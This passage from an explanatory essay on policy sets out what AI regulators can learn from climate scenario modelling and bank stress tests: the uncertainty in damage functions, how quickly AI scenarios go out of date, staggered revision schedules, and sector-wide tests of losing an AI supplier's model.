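Critics had questioned the choice of study before the retraction. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked why the NGFS had adopted a single paper when another had tested 800 plausible damage functions and found results ranging from large benefits to large losses. Carbon Tracker thought even the higher Phase V losses were far too low, because the function assumed that damage would grow smoothly. The NGFS could have met both objections by publishing results for a low, a middle and a high damage function. Banks would have seen how much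 the results depended on that choice, and they would still have had an estimate after losing one study.

### What AI regulators can borrow

The Centre for Future Generations lists the IPCC's socioeconomic pathways as one of the models for its AI scenarios. It borrowed their first step, cataloguing the forces that drive change, and their idea of setting a technology's future within wider patterns such as inequality and government capacity. But it warns that AI's pace, geopolitics and effect on its own development "limit the utility of historical analogies".

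Climate researchers have an agreed link between cause and effect, which AI researchers lack. In Hausfather's figures, the Medium scenario has 2,141 billion tonnes more emissions than Low and 1.1°C more warming, or about half a degree per thousand billion tonnes. People who disagreed about whether RCP8.5 would happen could still broadly agree on how much warming it would cause. AI analysts disagree about the input, the measure and the effect, and nobody can say in the same way how much more dangerous a model becomes if a company trains it with ten times the computing power.

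Climate scenarios also rely on disputed damage functions, which estimate the economic loss from a given amount of warming, and errors in one country's data could change a global result. Most of what governments want to know about AI, such as how many jobs it will replace or how much harm an attack will do, is more like these loss estimates than like the physics of warming. An AI scenario that gives a single figure for lost jobs therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as a single damage function.

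AI scenarios also go out of date much faster. Critics questioned RCP8.5's plausibility by 2017, six years after its developers described it in detail, and modellers replaced its successor in 2026. AI passed the OECD's "stalls" level within weeks of its publication. Climate modellers first met to plan the new set in June 2023 and released its emissions data in September 2026. At November's rate, METR's time horizon would grow more than a thousandfold in that time. Even over the NGFS's two-year cycle, it would grow a hundredfold.

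AI regulators could update some parts of a scenario more often than others. A storyline about who controls the best models may stay useful for two years, while the starting level and doubling time need revising every few months. Publishing the revision dates in advance would make it harder to present each revision as an admission of failure.

They could also copy how the NGFS traced the effects of the retraction. When METR corrected its inflated time horizons, a regulator with good records could have listed every threshold and deadline that relied on them. The same records could include the permitted uses of each scenario. A scenario that assumes today's AI laws stay unchanged would be labelled "laws of 2026" so that readers do not mistake it for the expected outcome.

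Bank stress tests also show how to extend GO-Science's shock tests from one department to a whole industry. A financial supervisor could ask each bank what it would lose if its main AI supplier withdrew a model for two weeks. As in the ECB's exercise, the first answers would probably be poor, and the supervisor would learn which banks had never estimated the loss.
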